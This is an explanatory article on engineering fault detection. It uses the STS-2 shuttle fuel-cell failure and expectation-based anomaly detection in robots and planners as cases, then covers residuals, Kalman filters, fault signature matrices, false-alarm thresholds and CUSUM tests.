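# Detecting faults by comparing expected with observed outcomes, and why rule-based systems fail in unforeseen situations

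## What faults and failures are, with a case from the second shuttle flight

Fault detection is the branch of engineering concerned with noticing when a machine or program has gone wrong. Its basic method is comparison. A person or part of the system checks what happens against a figure or description of what should happen. A steam boiler gauge with a red line on the dial is a simple example, and aircraft, chemical plants, computer networks and robots use more elaborate versions. Control engineers and designers of fault-tolerant computers have worked on the problem for decades, and artificial intelligence researchers have tried to build systems that also diagnose and correct faults.

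Many automatic systems act on stored rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". These rules cover the situations their designers thought of. How a system behaves in other situations is closely tied to fault detection, because the system needs some way to detect that its rules no longer apply.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. A *failure* is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, such as a defect, damage or a wrong line of code.

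A bedside alarm clock with a built-in calendar is set to ring at seven on weekdays. One line of its program sets February to 28 days in every year. That line is a fault, and it is *dormant* for years at a time, meaning that it has no effect. On Thursday 29 February 2024 the line takes effect, and the clock stores the date as 1 March. The wrong date is an error. The alarm still rings that morning because the clock works out the weekday from the stored date, and 1 March is a Friday. The next day is Friday, but the stored date is Saturday 2 March, so the alarm does not ring, which is a failure.

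An error does not have to lead to a failure. An owner who wants the alarm seven days a week would never experience a failure, even though the clock's date would be wrong. An owner who corrects the date on the Thursday evening removes the error before it does any harm, but the fault will still be there in 2028. Avižienis and colleagues call an error *latent* until it is detected, and they stress that many errors never reach the outside of the system.

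The chain also continues upwards, because a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that depends on it. The dead alarm is a fault in the household's morning routine, and it may make somebody late for work unless a phone alarm rings in the next room. Engineers call such a spare *redundancy*, and they install it so that a component's failure does not make the larger system fail.

Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what a system is for, not by its written specification. A program can meet its specification and still fail its users, in which case the fault lies in the specification. Sometimes people recognise the failure only from its consequences, and they may disagree about whether it was a failure at all. The word "hypothesized" in the definition of a fault also matters, because engineers often observe only an error or a failure and have to infer the cause, which they can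 get wrong.

### Unanticipated events

Only some faults have a known response. The computer scientist Randall Davis defined an *unanticipated event* as any occurrence that needs a response nobody has planned, analysed and settled beforehand. The definition appears in *Robustness and Transparency in Intelligent Systems*, a chapter he wrote in about 1987 for a National Research Council symposium on automation in space.

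Davis calls an event unanticipated when no response to it has been worked out in advance, which has little to do with how surprising it is. Losing a power source in orbit is a shock, but it is not unanticipated if the flight rules already specify what to do. A much less dramatic event can be unanticipated. Davis's example is a set of life-support readings that suggest a malfunction but match no known pattern, so someone has to reason out what could have produced them. Once engineers have analysed such an event and written down what to do, its next occurrence is anticipated.

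Davis thought such events were inevitable on the space station that NASA was then planning. A large system can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to analyse them all, and space was too unfamiliar for engineers to have a full catalogue of standard faults. He supported this argument with a case from the space shuttle's second flight.

### The fuel cell on STS-2

The shuttle *Columbia* lifted off on mission STS-2 on 12 November 1981 with astronauts Joe Engle and Richard Truly aboard and a little over five days of work planned. Three fuel cells supplied its electricity by combining hydrogen and oxygen in the presence of potassium hydroxide, a caustic alkali. The reaction also produced drinking water for the crew.

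The water has to leave the cell continuously. Damp hydrogen carries it out to a condenser, where it turns to liquid. One motor drives both the hydrogen pump and a spinning separator that throws the liquid outwards. Because water doesn't drain in weightlessness, it clings to the separator wall in a ring until a small nozzle picks it up and sends it to the storage tank. The drier hydrogen goes back to the cell. A meter at the outlet measures the water's pH, since a high value would mean potassium hydroxide was getting into the drinking supply.

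Three tasks occur in what followed: noticing that something is wrong, finding the cause, and choosing a remedy.

The ground team was slow to recognize the fault. Before launch the pH meters read high, and the team treated this as a familiar anomaly, though they had never explained it. The hydrogen and oxygen flow meters also read high at times, and the oxygen reading once went off the scale. An odd reading can come from a fault in the machine or in the instrument, and in both cases the team blamed the instrument.

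That habit had some basis. In *Space Shuttle Electrical Power Generation and Reactant Supply System*, William Simon of NASA's Johnson Space Center, who reviewed the early flights, lists malfunctioning flow meters among the minor fuel cell problems, separately from the failure on STS-2. The team may therefore have been right about the flow readings, but they were wrong about the pH, and they had no easy way to tell a false reading from a true one from the meters alone.

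About three hours into the flight, according to a timeline Davis adapted from a 1985 MITRE Corporation report, fuel cell 1 began to carry less of the electrical load and the other two took up the difference. *STS-2 Medical Report* (Pool, Johnson and Mason, 1982) puts the first evident trouble earlier, by two hours and 26 minutes after lift-off. Once someone noticed the problem, the search for a cause began. The weak output suggested that water was flooding the cell. So did the high pH reading that the team had dismissed before launch, because a flooded cell lets potassium hydroxide escape with the water.

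The obvious remedy for flooding is to purge the cell, which clears out the water. The controllers considered this but decided against it because purging would also have expelled potassium hydroxide, which might have solidified in the purge line. All three cells shared that line, so purging the flooded cell would have put the two healthy ones at risk.

At three hours 25 minutes the ground asked the crew to test the water's pH by hand, which would have settled whether the meter was correct. An hour later the crew were still too busy. Pool and colleagues report that the flight surgeon had worked out how to do the test with the urine test sticks in the medical kit, but the flight director judged that even this simple procedure would take too much time from a crowded schedule. The crew instead drew their water straight from the working fuel cells, and were to use the untested water in the tank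 only if they needed a large quantity. For small amounts, at least, this was sensible whether or not the meter was correct.

Cell 1 shed much more of its load at four hours 40 minutes, which left no doubt that it had failed. Eleven minutes later it was disconnected from the electrical system and shut down. NASA's *Space Shuttle Missions Summary* puts the failure at four hours 45 minutes, which roughly agrees.

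At five hours 48 minutes, almost an hour after the shutdown, engineers in the mission evaluation room recognised that the stopped cell, which was supposed to be safe, could fail in a way nobody had identified before. The gas pressure in a stopped cell falls slowly, but it can fall at different rates on the hydrogen and oxygen sides. If the difference grows large enough, bubbles of one gas can cross to the other side, and the two may combine explosively. AmericaSpace's *Rolling Out on High Final* (2016) gives a different reason for the alarm, that the electricity might be splitting water in the cell back into an explosive mixture of hydrogen and oxygen.

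No procedure existed for this. The remedy, at seven hours 52 minutes, was to restart the cell with its supply valves closed. The cell consumed the hydrogen and oxygen still inside it, its voltage fell to zero, and too little gas remained to explode.

The decision about the mission's length was different because a flight rule covered it. NASA's *40 Years Ago* explains that with two working fuel cells, the rules permitted only a minimum mission of 54 hours. Managers deliberated and then, in the words of a NASA mission report, "decided to go by the book". One broken part had therefore led to both an anticipated event, the loss of a cell, and an unanticipated one, the possible explosion, and the rules covered only the first. *Columbia* landed after 54 hours and 13 minutes, with more than 90 per cent of the high-priority flight tests done.

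The underlying fault was found only after the landing. A small particle had blocked the nozzle in the water separator of cell 1, and the pH meter had been working correctly. Simon confirms the main points but identifies the blocked part as an aspirator (a suction device) on the rim of the hydrogen pump's impeller. He reports that water backed up through the pump into the power section and flooded several of the individual cells stacked inside it, which raised the pH and lowered the voltage.

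In the terms used for the alarm clock, the particle was the fault, and the error was that water collected in the separator instead of going to the tank. The separator's failure to remove water was then a fault for the fuel cell, where the flooding was an error and the lost output a failure. The dead cell was in turn a fault for *Columbia*'s electrical supply, but the supply did not fail, because two other cells could carry the load. Losing the cell shortened the mission by three days.

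How far back a fault must be traced depends on the purpose of the diagnosis. During the flight nobody knew about the particle, but the controllers had traced the trouble back to flooding, and that was enough for them to consider a purge, shut the cell down and make it safe. Engineers needed the full explanation to prevent a recurrence. They redesigned the pump without the aspirator, changed some of its materials, added filters, and gave more attention to the pump's electric current in ground checks.

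Automatic equipment handled the routine monitoring on STS-2, but Davis says that people did the reasoning. They knew how the parts connected, what each part did, and enough chemistry and physics to predict what a flooded or idle cell would do next. The decision not to purge, for example, required one fact about plumbing and one about potassium hydroxide. Davis proposed giving computers the same kind of knowledge, which he thought the expert systems of his day lacked, and conceded that doing so was "no small undertaking".

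He wanted it because people were running out of capacity. On a later shuttle flight, STS-9, a single alarm went off more than 250,000 times in three days because of an unforeseen sensitivity to temperature and an oversight in the software. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, so many alarms sounded that they masked one another. The STS-2 failure was easier to handle than either of these. One of three cells failed slowly, and specialists on the ground had hours to think. The case is good evidence that people who understand a device can cope with an event nobody planned for when they have that much time, but it is no evidence that a machine can.

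Two claims recur in the research on automating this work. The first is that a system can detect its own failure only if it has an expectation, meaning a specification of what should have happened. The second is that a system with fixed rules and goals will fail when an unanticipated event occurs.

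## Detecting a failure as a mismatch between expectation and observation

In *AI Magazine* in 2008, Michael Anderson, Don Perlis and colleagues, who build programs that monitor themselves, gave a compact form to the claim that a system can detect its own failure only if it has an expectation. They define an anomaly as two statements that are true at the same time: Exp(E), meaning the system expects E, and Obs(not-E), meaning it observes E to be false. E can be anything the system can both state and check, such as "the door is open". Planning researchers call the same pair a *discrepancy*.

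In *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005), Anderson and Perlis described a reasoning program that plays the part of someone waiting in a restaurant for a friend due at noon. The program takes one step a minute. At 11:59 its beliefs include "I do not see her" and "expect to see her at 12:00", and it has a rule that turns an expectation into an ordinary belief once its time comes. By 12:02 the program's store of beliefs contains both "I see her" and "I do not see her". At 12:03 another rule, which looks only for a statement stored beside its negation, records a contradiction, so the program needs no special concept of lateness to detect the mismatch.

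The expectation must include a time, or the friend could be late forever without contradicting it. Obs(not-E) also requires more than failing to see E. Anderson and Perlis point out that a perception system should not normally report everything it fails to see, but that it can usefully report the absence of something it is looking for. A diner with her back to the door has not observed that her friend is absent. The system can therefore also use an expectation to decide where to look.

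### The car at the fence

Anderson and Perlis illustrate the lack of an expectation with a robot car that kept trying to drive through a fence it could not see. The car was an entry in the 2004 Grand Challenge, a 142-mile driverless race across the Mojave Desert run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. They do not name the car, but the closest match in DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) is Team Caltech's, which veered off the course at mile 1.3, went through a fence, and could not get back through it to return to the road. Caltech says the car had steered around dozens of sagebrush bushes before a barbed-wire fence caught it.

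Anderson and Perlis propose that the car should expect to make forward progress. Suppose the control program sets a speed of 4 metres a second for 10 seconds. The car should then be about 40 metres further on. If satellite positioning shows that it has moved less than a metre, the car has found a discrepancy without detecting the fence. Expecting the way ahead to be clear would not have helped, because the car would have checked this with the same sensors that could not detect the fence. Expecting the wheels to turn when the throttle opens might not have helped either, because the wheels could have been spinning in the sand.

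An expectation this general also catches failures whose causes nobody has listed. According to DARPA's report, the car from the team SciAutonics I left the route and stood still for 90 minutes while its sensors searched for the route. The Golem Group's car stopped on a steep hill, in gear and with its engine running, because it did not have enough throttle to climb. The expectation of forward progress would have flagged both failures, as well as the car at the fence, but it could not have told the three causes apart.

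The expectation of progress needs a condition. At mile 6.0 the organisers paused the Digital Auto Drive team's car to let a recovery truck through, and a car that always expected progress would have reported a failure when nothing was wrong. A usable version is "if the program commands motion and nobody has ordered a pause, the position changes". Detecting the failure would not by itself have moved the car at the fence to the right side of it. Anderson and Perlis call noticing the lack of progress only "the first step to overcoming the problem".

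### The premises of the argument

The general argument is short:

1. A failure is a departure from what should happen.
2. A system has access to its situation only through its observations.
3. An observation gives what is the case, and does not include what should be the case.
4. A system that detects a failure must therefore hold some standard of what should happen, and compare its observations with it.

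The first premise restates the definition of failure as a departure from correct service. The argument depends mostly on the third. A speed reading of zero is right for a van parked outside a customer's house and wrong for the same van on an open road, and you can't tell the two cases apart from the reading alone.

The word "hold" is the weak point, because a standard can exist in several places. Anyone watching the car at the fence would have had one. Schmill, Oates and colleagues observe in *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems* that people often notice a machine's failure as easily as they notice their own plans going wrong, because they have explicit expectations about both, while the machine often does not detect the failure. The car's designers also had a standard, since they wanted the car to follow the route to the finish. That standard could help the car only if some part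 of the car compared its progress with the standard.

A designer can build the comparison into the machine. A boiler's safety valve opens at a set pressure, so the designer's standard is built into the spring, and the valve cannot examine or change it. A planning program can instead store its expectations as statements, work out new ones when the plan changes, and delete those that no longer apply.

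A safety valve is enough to satisfy the argument's conclusion. Anderson, Perlis and colleagues want systems that hold their own expectations, but the four steps above do not show that every system needs to.

A system can learn its expectations instead of getting them ready-made from its designer, and Schmill and colleagues allow for this. In one of Anderson and Perlis's experiments, a program moved around an eight-by-eight grid with rewards in two opposite corners. It recorded its average reward per move, the average time between rewards and the amount of reward in each square, and used these figures as expectations. The researchers had chosen which figures to record, so they still partly determined the program's expectations.

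### What a delivery van should check

Checking only that each action in a plan had its intended effect misses some failures. Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder (2019) show this in *Is Everything Going According to Plan?*, where they compare the expectations used in research on goal reasoning, which concerns agents that can form and change their own goals.

Take a driverless van that has to deliver a parcel. Its plan has four actions:

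1. Load the parcel and shut the depot door.
2. Drive to a junction.
3. Drive from the junction to the customer's house.
4. Leave the parcel inside the customer's gate.

Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before it starts, and *effects*, which should be true afterwards. The last action, for example, requires the van to be at the house, the parcel to be aboard and the gate to be unlocked. The van should now be at the junction, and it can check any relevant fact by radio.

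*Immediate expectations* are the effects of the last action and the preconditions of the next one. Here, the only immediate expectation is that the van is at the junction.

*State expectations* cover the whole predicted situation. The program starts with a full description of the world and updates it after each action. At the junction, it expects the van to be there, the parcel aboard, the depot door shut and the gate unlocked. It also expects a side lane that is not on the route to be dry, because it was dry when the van set out.

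*Informed expectations* include only the accumulated effects of the van's own actions. The van should be at the junction with the parcel aboard, and the depot door should be shut. The gate and the lane are not included because the van has done nothing to either.

*Regression expectations* come from working backwards from the goal. For each action, the program takes the conditions needed afterwards, removes those the action will bring about, and adds the action's preconditions. In symbols,

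reg(i−1) = (reg(i) − add(i)) ∪ pre(i),

where reg(i) is the set of conditions needed after action i, add(i) is what the action makes true, and pre(i) is its preconditions. The goal is "parcel at the house". Going back over the last action gives "van at the house, parcel aboard, gate unlocked". Going back over the drive from the junction replaces "van at the house" with "van at the junction". Those three conditions are the smallest set that guarantees the rest of the plan can succeed, provided that the descriptions of the actions are correct.

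*Goldilocks expectations* are for an agent that has a plan but no stated goal. The program treats everything the plan will have brought about by the end as the goal and works backwards from there. For the van, this adds "depot door shut" to the three regression conditions.

The table shows whether each kind of expectation would produce a discrepancy at this point in the journey.

| Event | Immediate | State | Informed | Regression | Goldilocks |
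|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The van has stopped short of the junction | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The parcel has fallen out on the road | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The customer has locked the gate | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The depot door has blown open | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The side lane has turned to mud | no | yes | no | no | no |

A van with only immediate expectations would discover that the parcel was missing when it reached the house and checked the preconditions for leaving the parcel there. The drive would be wasted, but the van would at least detect the failure. It would never detect some others. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe an agent that must switch on several beacons while an opponent switches one off after the agent has moved on. No later action depends on that beacon, so the agent completes its plan with the task undone. The same would happen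 if the van had two parcels to deliver and somebody stole the first from the doorstep during the second delivery.

State expectations catch every event in the table, including the muddy lane, which does not matter. A van that replanned whenever some distant fact changed would waste a lot of effort and have to check more facts. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues report that, in experiments, agents with informed expectations used fewer resources for sensing than agents with state expectations and still achieved all their goals.

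The depot door is the hardest case to judge. If the company cares only about the parcel, regression expectations correctly omit the door, while state, informed and Goldilocks expectations raise a false alarm. If the company also wants its depot shut but nobody included that in the goal, regression expectations miss a real failure. The choice between the kinds of expectation therefore depends partly on how well the stated goal captures what people want. It also depends on whether the agent has both a goal and a complete plan, which regression requires. Informed expectations can be used when one of them is missing.

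These facts are either true or false. For a quantity such as fuel, the program can predict a range instead. If the tank holds 29 to 31 litres and the next drive uses 4, the program predicts that 25 to 27 litres will remain, so a reading of 22 is a discrepancy. How wide to make the range is a separate problem.

### Shakey and Schank

Regression expectations date from the early 1970s, when researchers at the Stanford Research Institute were working on a robot called Shakey. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, describe it as a cart the size of a small refrigerator, with touch-sensitive feelers and a television camera that shook when it moved. Most earlier research on problem solving had dealt with chess, puzzles and theorem proving, where researchers could assume that an action had exactly the result in its description. They could not assume this of a real robot. Munson (1971),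 in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, argued that a robot must monitor the success of its plan if its software cannot fully model its surroundings.

*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) described a program that detected such mismatches. For each point in a plan, it computed a "kernel model", the set of facts that had to be true for the remaining actions to work. Before each action, the program looked for a kernel that held, starting with the one for the completed task and working back towards the start. If the final kernel held, the task was done. If an earlier one held, the robot carried out the action that followed it. If none held, the robot needed a new plan.

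Fikes described how he expected a run to go. The robot has to push three boxes together, but its model puts box 1 in the wrong place, omits box 5 and lists a closed door as open. On its way to box 1, the robot bumps into box 5, photographs it and adds it to the model. The kernel for going to box 1 still holds, so the robot tries again by a different route. It arrives at the recorded position of box 1, touches nothing, takes another picture and corrects the model. In the corrected model, box 1 is already next to box 2, so the robot skips pushing them together. When it later finds the door closed, no kernel holds and it has to plan a longer route through two other doors.

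The missing box was a clear discrepancy but a welcome one, because part of the work was already done. Fikes and Nilsson explain that the planned and actual situations rarely match exactly and do not need to, since most facts about a situation do not affect whether the plan will succeed.

Roger Schank, who came to expectation failure through the study of human memory, argued in *Dynamic Memory* (1982) that people understand events using expectations from earlier experience, and learn when those expectations fail. Someone who expects to pay after a meal but is asked to pay first has a reason to remember that restaurant and to expect something different next time. Schank treated a mismatch mainly as a reason to revise the expectation, whereas an engineer usually thinks first of repairing the machine.

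### Limit checks and error codes

Many devices detect trouble without appearing to predict anything. A carbon dioxide alarm, for example, sounds when the level passes a threshold. It doesn't forecast the level, so a critic could say it works without any expectation.

Davis answered this in his chapter on the space station, arguing that even a program as simple as a carbon dioxide monitor contains a model, although nobody has written it out. The program's design assumes that the sensor responds to the gas in a known way, that the gas is evenly spread through the air, and that levels below the threshold are safe. Any of these simplifications can be wrong. Exhaled air does not rise in weightlessness, so if a fan stops, carbon dioxide can collect around a sleeping astronaut's head while a sensor across the cabin shows a safe level.

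Error codes work in much the same way. When a program asks for a file and receives the code for "file not found", somebody has already written a test into the operating system that checks the expectation that the file exists against the files on the disk. Two thermometers that disagree are a slightly harder case, because a program can detect the conflict without predicting any temperature. The expectation is that their readings should agree.

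If every threshold counts as an expectation, as this reply holds, then the claim that detection requires an expectation is nearly true by definition. The claim is still useful because engineers can use it to find the assumptions behind an alarm, which suggest where the alarm will fail. But it does not support the stronger claim that a system must form explicit expectations of its own.

Davis favored explicit models for a different reason. He argued that overriding a life-support program means deciding that its model does not fit the situation. People can make that decision on good grounds only if they can find out what the model assumes, which is difficult when the assumptions are buried in the code.

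### When the expectation is wrong

An expectation normally assumes that the model of the world is correct (M), that the machine is working (D) and that the sensors are accurate (S). If M, D and S together imply that the system will observe E, then observing not-E implies that at least one of the three is false, but not which one.

Shakey's program handled the missing box by changing its model, which was the right response in Fikes's example. But Fikes and Nilsson acknowledge that the program did not consider that a sensor might be wrong. People can also leave a mismatch unexplained, as the STS-2 team did before launch with a high pH reading that was accurate.

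Schmill and colleagues try to consider more than one explanation for a mismatch. In their grid example, somebody moves a reward to another square. The program arrives at the old square and its position readings are as expected, but the reward does not appear. This could mean that the reward sensor has failed or that the program's model is out of date, and the program assigns a probability to each. An earlier version responded to the mismatch without this intermediate step, which the researchers added because a single mismatch could point to several failures.

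Muñoz-Avila and colleagues also describe *metacognitive* expectations, which concern the agent's own reasoning. Their example is a self-driving car that stops much sooner than predicted because of a mechanical problem. Comparing the car's predicted and actual positions reveals the discrepancy, but not that its model of braking no longer fits the car. The metacognitive expectation is that the agent's reasoning should produce an explanation for any discrepancy it finds. If it doesn't, that is itself a discrepancy, which prompts the agent to examine its model. As of 2019, human experts still had to supply such expectations.

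So a mismatch does not prove that the machine is faulty. Comparison is still necessary, though, because an error in the expectation also shows up as a mismatch.

A wrong expectation is more troubling when it produces no mismatch. Suppose the alarm clock that gives every February 28 days checked its date against a calendar calculated by the same line of code. On 29 February both would give 1 March, and the check would pass. An expectation is useful only if the fault it is meant to reveal does not affect it. For the car at the fence, satellite positioning met this requirement, but the obstacle sensors did not.

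### When the outcome matches but the work is poor

The van could also deliver the parcel five hours late, after driving round the town twice, and every expectation in the table would still hold. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues distinguish this case from a failure of execution. The plan works, but its quality is unsatisfactory, for instance because it takes too long.

Shakey's monitor was built to favor continuing with the existing plan, or reusing part of it, on the assumption that making a new one took a lot of computation. Fikes and Nilsson note that a new plan might have been more efficient when the robot found itself in an unexpected situation, but the monitor would have reported success either way.

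Anderson and Perlis give a more serious case. A satellite received a command to turn and look at an object away from Earth, but no command to turn back. Once it had turned, it could no longer receive instructions and was lost. The satellite had turned as commanded, so a check on the turn alone would have found nothing wrong.

The natural fix is to add the missing expectation. The van can be given a delivery deadline, and the satellite can be given an expectation of frequent communication from Earth, as Anderson and Perlis suggest. Attaching expectations to whole tasks as well as to single actions also helps. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues use a strategy game in which an army unit must be in a region before it can make its next move. The unit is there, so the action's precondition holds, but the larger task requires the player to control the region, and an enemy unit has entered it. Checking the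 task's expectations catches this before the player commits to further moves.

These additions help with failures that somebody has anticipated. Davis observed that the methods for producing reliable software ensure that a program matches its specification, which by definition omits unanticipated events. A list of expectations has the same limitation. A van may meet its deadline but leave a box of wine glasses upside down. This is a silent failure because the van will report a successful delivery.

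### What a mismatch is worth

Detecting a failure requires having a standard somewhere in the system and comparing observations with it, but the standard can be as simple as a threshold. A mismatch is evidence of failure but not proof, and the absence of a mismatch does not guarantee that the system is working correctly.

Some invented figures show how strong such evidence might be. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 deliveries fail, and that the van's checks flag 90 of them. Suppose that muddy lanes and bad sensors also cause the checks to flag 5 per cent of the 9,900 successful deliveries, or 495. Of the 585 flagged deliveries, 90 have failed, which is about 15 per cent. A mismatch therefore raises the probability of failure from 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, enough to justify a second look but probably not enough to send the van back to the depot. The checks miss the other 10 failures,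 which are among the 9,415 deliveries with no mismatch.

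## Measuring the mismatch and setting the alarm threshold

The van that expects to have 25 to 27 litres of fuel left needs somebody to choose that range. If the range is too narrow, a headwind will produce a discrepancy, and if it is too wide, a slow leak will not. Control engineers, who keep machines and industrial processes at their intended settings, have turned this choice into a calculation. They call the machine or process the *plant*, run a mathematical model beside it, and subtract the model's prediction from the measurement:

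r = y − ŷ

Here y is the measured value, ŷ is the predicted value and r is the residual. An alarm sounds when r, or a quantity calculated from it, passes a threshold. Chow and Willsky, in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, divide this process into two stages, which they call residual generation and decision making.

In an invented example, a water tank holds 10,000 litres, a pump adds 22 litres a second, and a factory draws off the same amount. The simplest protection is a limit check, such as an alarm that sounds if the volume drops below 9,000 litres. A leak of 2 litres a second would take more than eight minutes to set off the alarm, and would never do so if an automatic valve kept topping up the tank. A model that adds the inflow and subtracts the outflow predicts the volume at every second, so the leak shows up much sooner as a growing gap between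 the predicted and measured volumes.

### Observers and the Kalman filter

A model that only adds up flows will slowly go wrong by itself. Every small error in the flow figures stays in the prediction, and after a day the gap could be hundreds of litres with nothing broken. Engineers therefore use an *observer*, which is a model that corrects itself by a fraction of each residual:

r(k) = y(k) − C x̂(k)

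x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + L r(k)

x̂ is the estimate of the plant's internal state at step k, and u is the known input. A describes how the state changes by itself, B how the input changes it, and C how the sensors measure it. L is the *gain*, the fraction of the residual added to the estimate. For the tank, x̂ is the estimated volume, u is the net inflow, and A, B and C are all 1. Suppose the sensor takes one measurement a second and the gain is 0.2.

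When a leak of 2 litres a second begins, the residuals are −2, −3.6, −4.9 and −5.9 litres, and they level off at −10. At that point the observer corrects its estimate by 2 litres every second, which matches the leak. If a level gauge suddenly starts to read 10 litres low, the residuals are −10, −8, −6.4 and −5.1 litres, and they continue to shrink towards zero because the observer gradually adjusts its estimate to match the false reading. A detector that misses the fault in the first few seconds may therefore never detect it.

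A lower gain makes the leak's residual larger but slower to develop. With a gain of 0.5, the residual would settle at only −4 litres. With a gain of 0.05, it would reach −40 litres, but that would take a minute or more, and the observer would correct its own errors slowly.

A *Kalman filter* is an observer that calculates the gain from the amount of random disturbance in the plant and in the sensors. For a single quantity such as the tank's volume, the gain is

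K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance (the average squared error) of the prediction and R is the variance of the sensor. A noisy sensor gives a small gain, so the filter relies mostly on its prediction. If the gauge has a variance of 4 and random disturbances to the flow add 0.2 every second, P settles at 1 and the gain is 0.2, as above.

Engineers call the residual of a Kalman filter the *innovation*, because it is the part of the measurement that the filter could not predict. Its variance is P + R, which is 5 for the tank, so its standard deviation is about 2.24 litres. Willsky explains in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* (1984) why innovations are useful for finding faults. They average zero and are unrelated to earlier ones if the model is correct, but contain a pattern if it is wrong. A designer therefore knows in advance how healthy residuals should behave and how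 large they should be.

### Telling one fault from another

The leak and the misreading gauge both push the residual to −10 litres, but in different ways. Willsky calls the pattern that a fault produces in the residuals over time its *signature*. In the *generalized likelihood ratio* method, a single filter runs on the assumption that nothing has failed. The designer calculates the signature of each kind of fault in advance, for each possible starting time. The program then measures how closely the observed residuals match each signature, and can also estimate the size of the fault.

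In the tank, a leak and a sudden gauge error are hard to tell apart at first. Ignoring noise, four seconds of residuals from the leak are only about four times as probable under the leak as under the best-fitting sudden gauge error. After ten seconds, they are about three million times as probable. Waiting longer gives the program more information but delays the response, a trade-off Willsky describes as typical of all such problems.

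An alternative is to run a bank of Kalman filters, each built for a different condition, such as a healthy tank, a leaking tank or a worn pump. The filter with the smallest innovations, relative to the size its own model predicts, probably has the right model. Bayes' rule turns this comparison into a probability for each condition. Willsky points out that a probability close to zero grows back very slowly, and if the computer rounds it to zero, it stays there. He and his colleagues therefore set a minimum probability of between one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand.

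Designers can also build several residuals, each sensitive to some faults and insensitive to others. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) gives the usual name for the resulting table, a *fault signature matrix*. Suppose the tank's inlet pipe has two flow meters, A and B, one after the other. Someone can also work out the inflow from the level gauge and the amount drawn off. Comparing these three figures in pairs gives three residuals:

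| Fault | A minus B | A minus gauge | B minus gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter A misreads | yes | yes | no |
| Meter B misreads | yes | no | yes |
| The level gauge drifts | no | yes | yes |
| The tank leaks | no | yes | yes |

The pattern of residuals can identify a fault in either meter, but it cannot distinguish a drifting gauge from a leak. The observer cannot distinguish them either, because a gauge that drifts down by 2 litres every second leaves exactly the same residuals as a leak of 2 litres a second. Telling them apart requires another sensor or a check for water on the floor. Larger plants need a more systematic way to identify the faulty part from such patterns.

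Chow, Lou and colleagues call comparisons of this kind *parity checks* in *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection* (1984). A parity check combines present and sometimes past measurements into a value that stays close to zero while the plant works normally. For the tank, one such check is this second's volume minus both the last second's volume and the net inflow.

That check needs no observer, but it detects slow faults poorly. The leak shifts its result by only 2 litres each time, which is about 0.7 of a standard deviation when the noise of the two gauge readings is combined. In the Kalman filter, the effect of the same leak builds up to about 4.5 standard deviations.

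With these methods, a designer can install fewer duplicate sensors. Isermann's *Model-based fault-detection and diagnosis* describes an electric motor that drives part of an aircraft's cabin pressure control. Four measurements were enough to detect several different faults when parity checks were combined with *parameter estimation*, in which a program repeatedly calculates the machine's physical constants from its behaviour and checks whether they change.

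### How often a healthy plant raises the alarm

If the tank's innovations follow a Gaussian distribution and the alarm sounds whenever one is more than three standard deviations (about 6.7 litres) from zero, a healthy tank will set off the alarm in about 0.27 per cent of samples. At one sample a second, that is about 233 false alarms a day, or about one every six minutes.

If the tank leaks once a year, its owner will get about 85,000 false alarms for each leak, and most owners would disconnect the alarm within a week.

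Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of small faults. A leak of about 0.45 litres a second shifts the average innovation by one standard deviation once its effect has settled. The following table gives the average time a simple threshold takes to detect a steady shift of that size.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | False alarms a day | Average time to catch the shift |
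|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,931 | 6 seconds |
| 3 | 233 | 44 seconds |
| 4 | 5.5 | 12 minutes |
| 5 | 0.05 | 8.8 hours |

The delay grows so quickly because the detector tests each sample separately. The average residual stays small during the leak, so the alarm doesn't sound until a large random fluctuation pushes a residual over the threshold.

Willsky mentions a common way to reduce false alarms, the *persistence test*, in which the signal must stay beyond the threshold for some time. If the tank's alarm required two successive innovations beyond three standard deviations, a healthy tank would set it off about once every day and a half, and a momentary electrical spike would not trigger it. But the small leak would go unnoticed for an average of 33 minutes, so the persistence test is suited to large, lasting faults and is little help in detecting small ones.

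### Adding up small deviations

A leak that is too small to stand out in any one sample will still push most of the samples the same way. The *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, adds up these small pushes. If z is the innovation divided by its standard deviation, the test keeps two running totals:

S⁺(i) = max(0, S⁺(i−1) + z(i) − k)

S⁻(i) = max(0, S⁻(i−1) − z(i) − k)

S⁺ grows when the values run high and S⁻ when they run low. Subtracting the *allowance* k at every step keeps ordinary noise from building up, and neither total can fall below zero. The alarm sounds when either total exceeds a limit h. A common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5.

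*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, gives an example in which a quantity with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5 has seven normal readings before its average rises to about 56.5. The next five values of z are 1.95, 1.89, 1.86, 1.14 and 1.43. None comes near three standard deviations, and a simple threshold raises no alarm in any of the 15 readings. S⁺, however, rises from 0.14 to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, passing the limit of 5 at the fifth reading after the change.

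The same chapter compares the average number of samples before an alarm for the two tests:

| Shift in the average (standard deviations) | Threshold of 3 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (healthy) | 370.40 | 465.44 |
| 0.5 | 155.22 | 38.00 |
| 1 | 43.89 | 10.38 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 4.01 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.57 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 2.01 |

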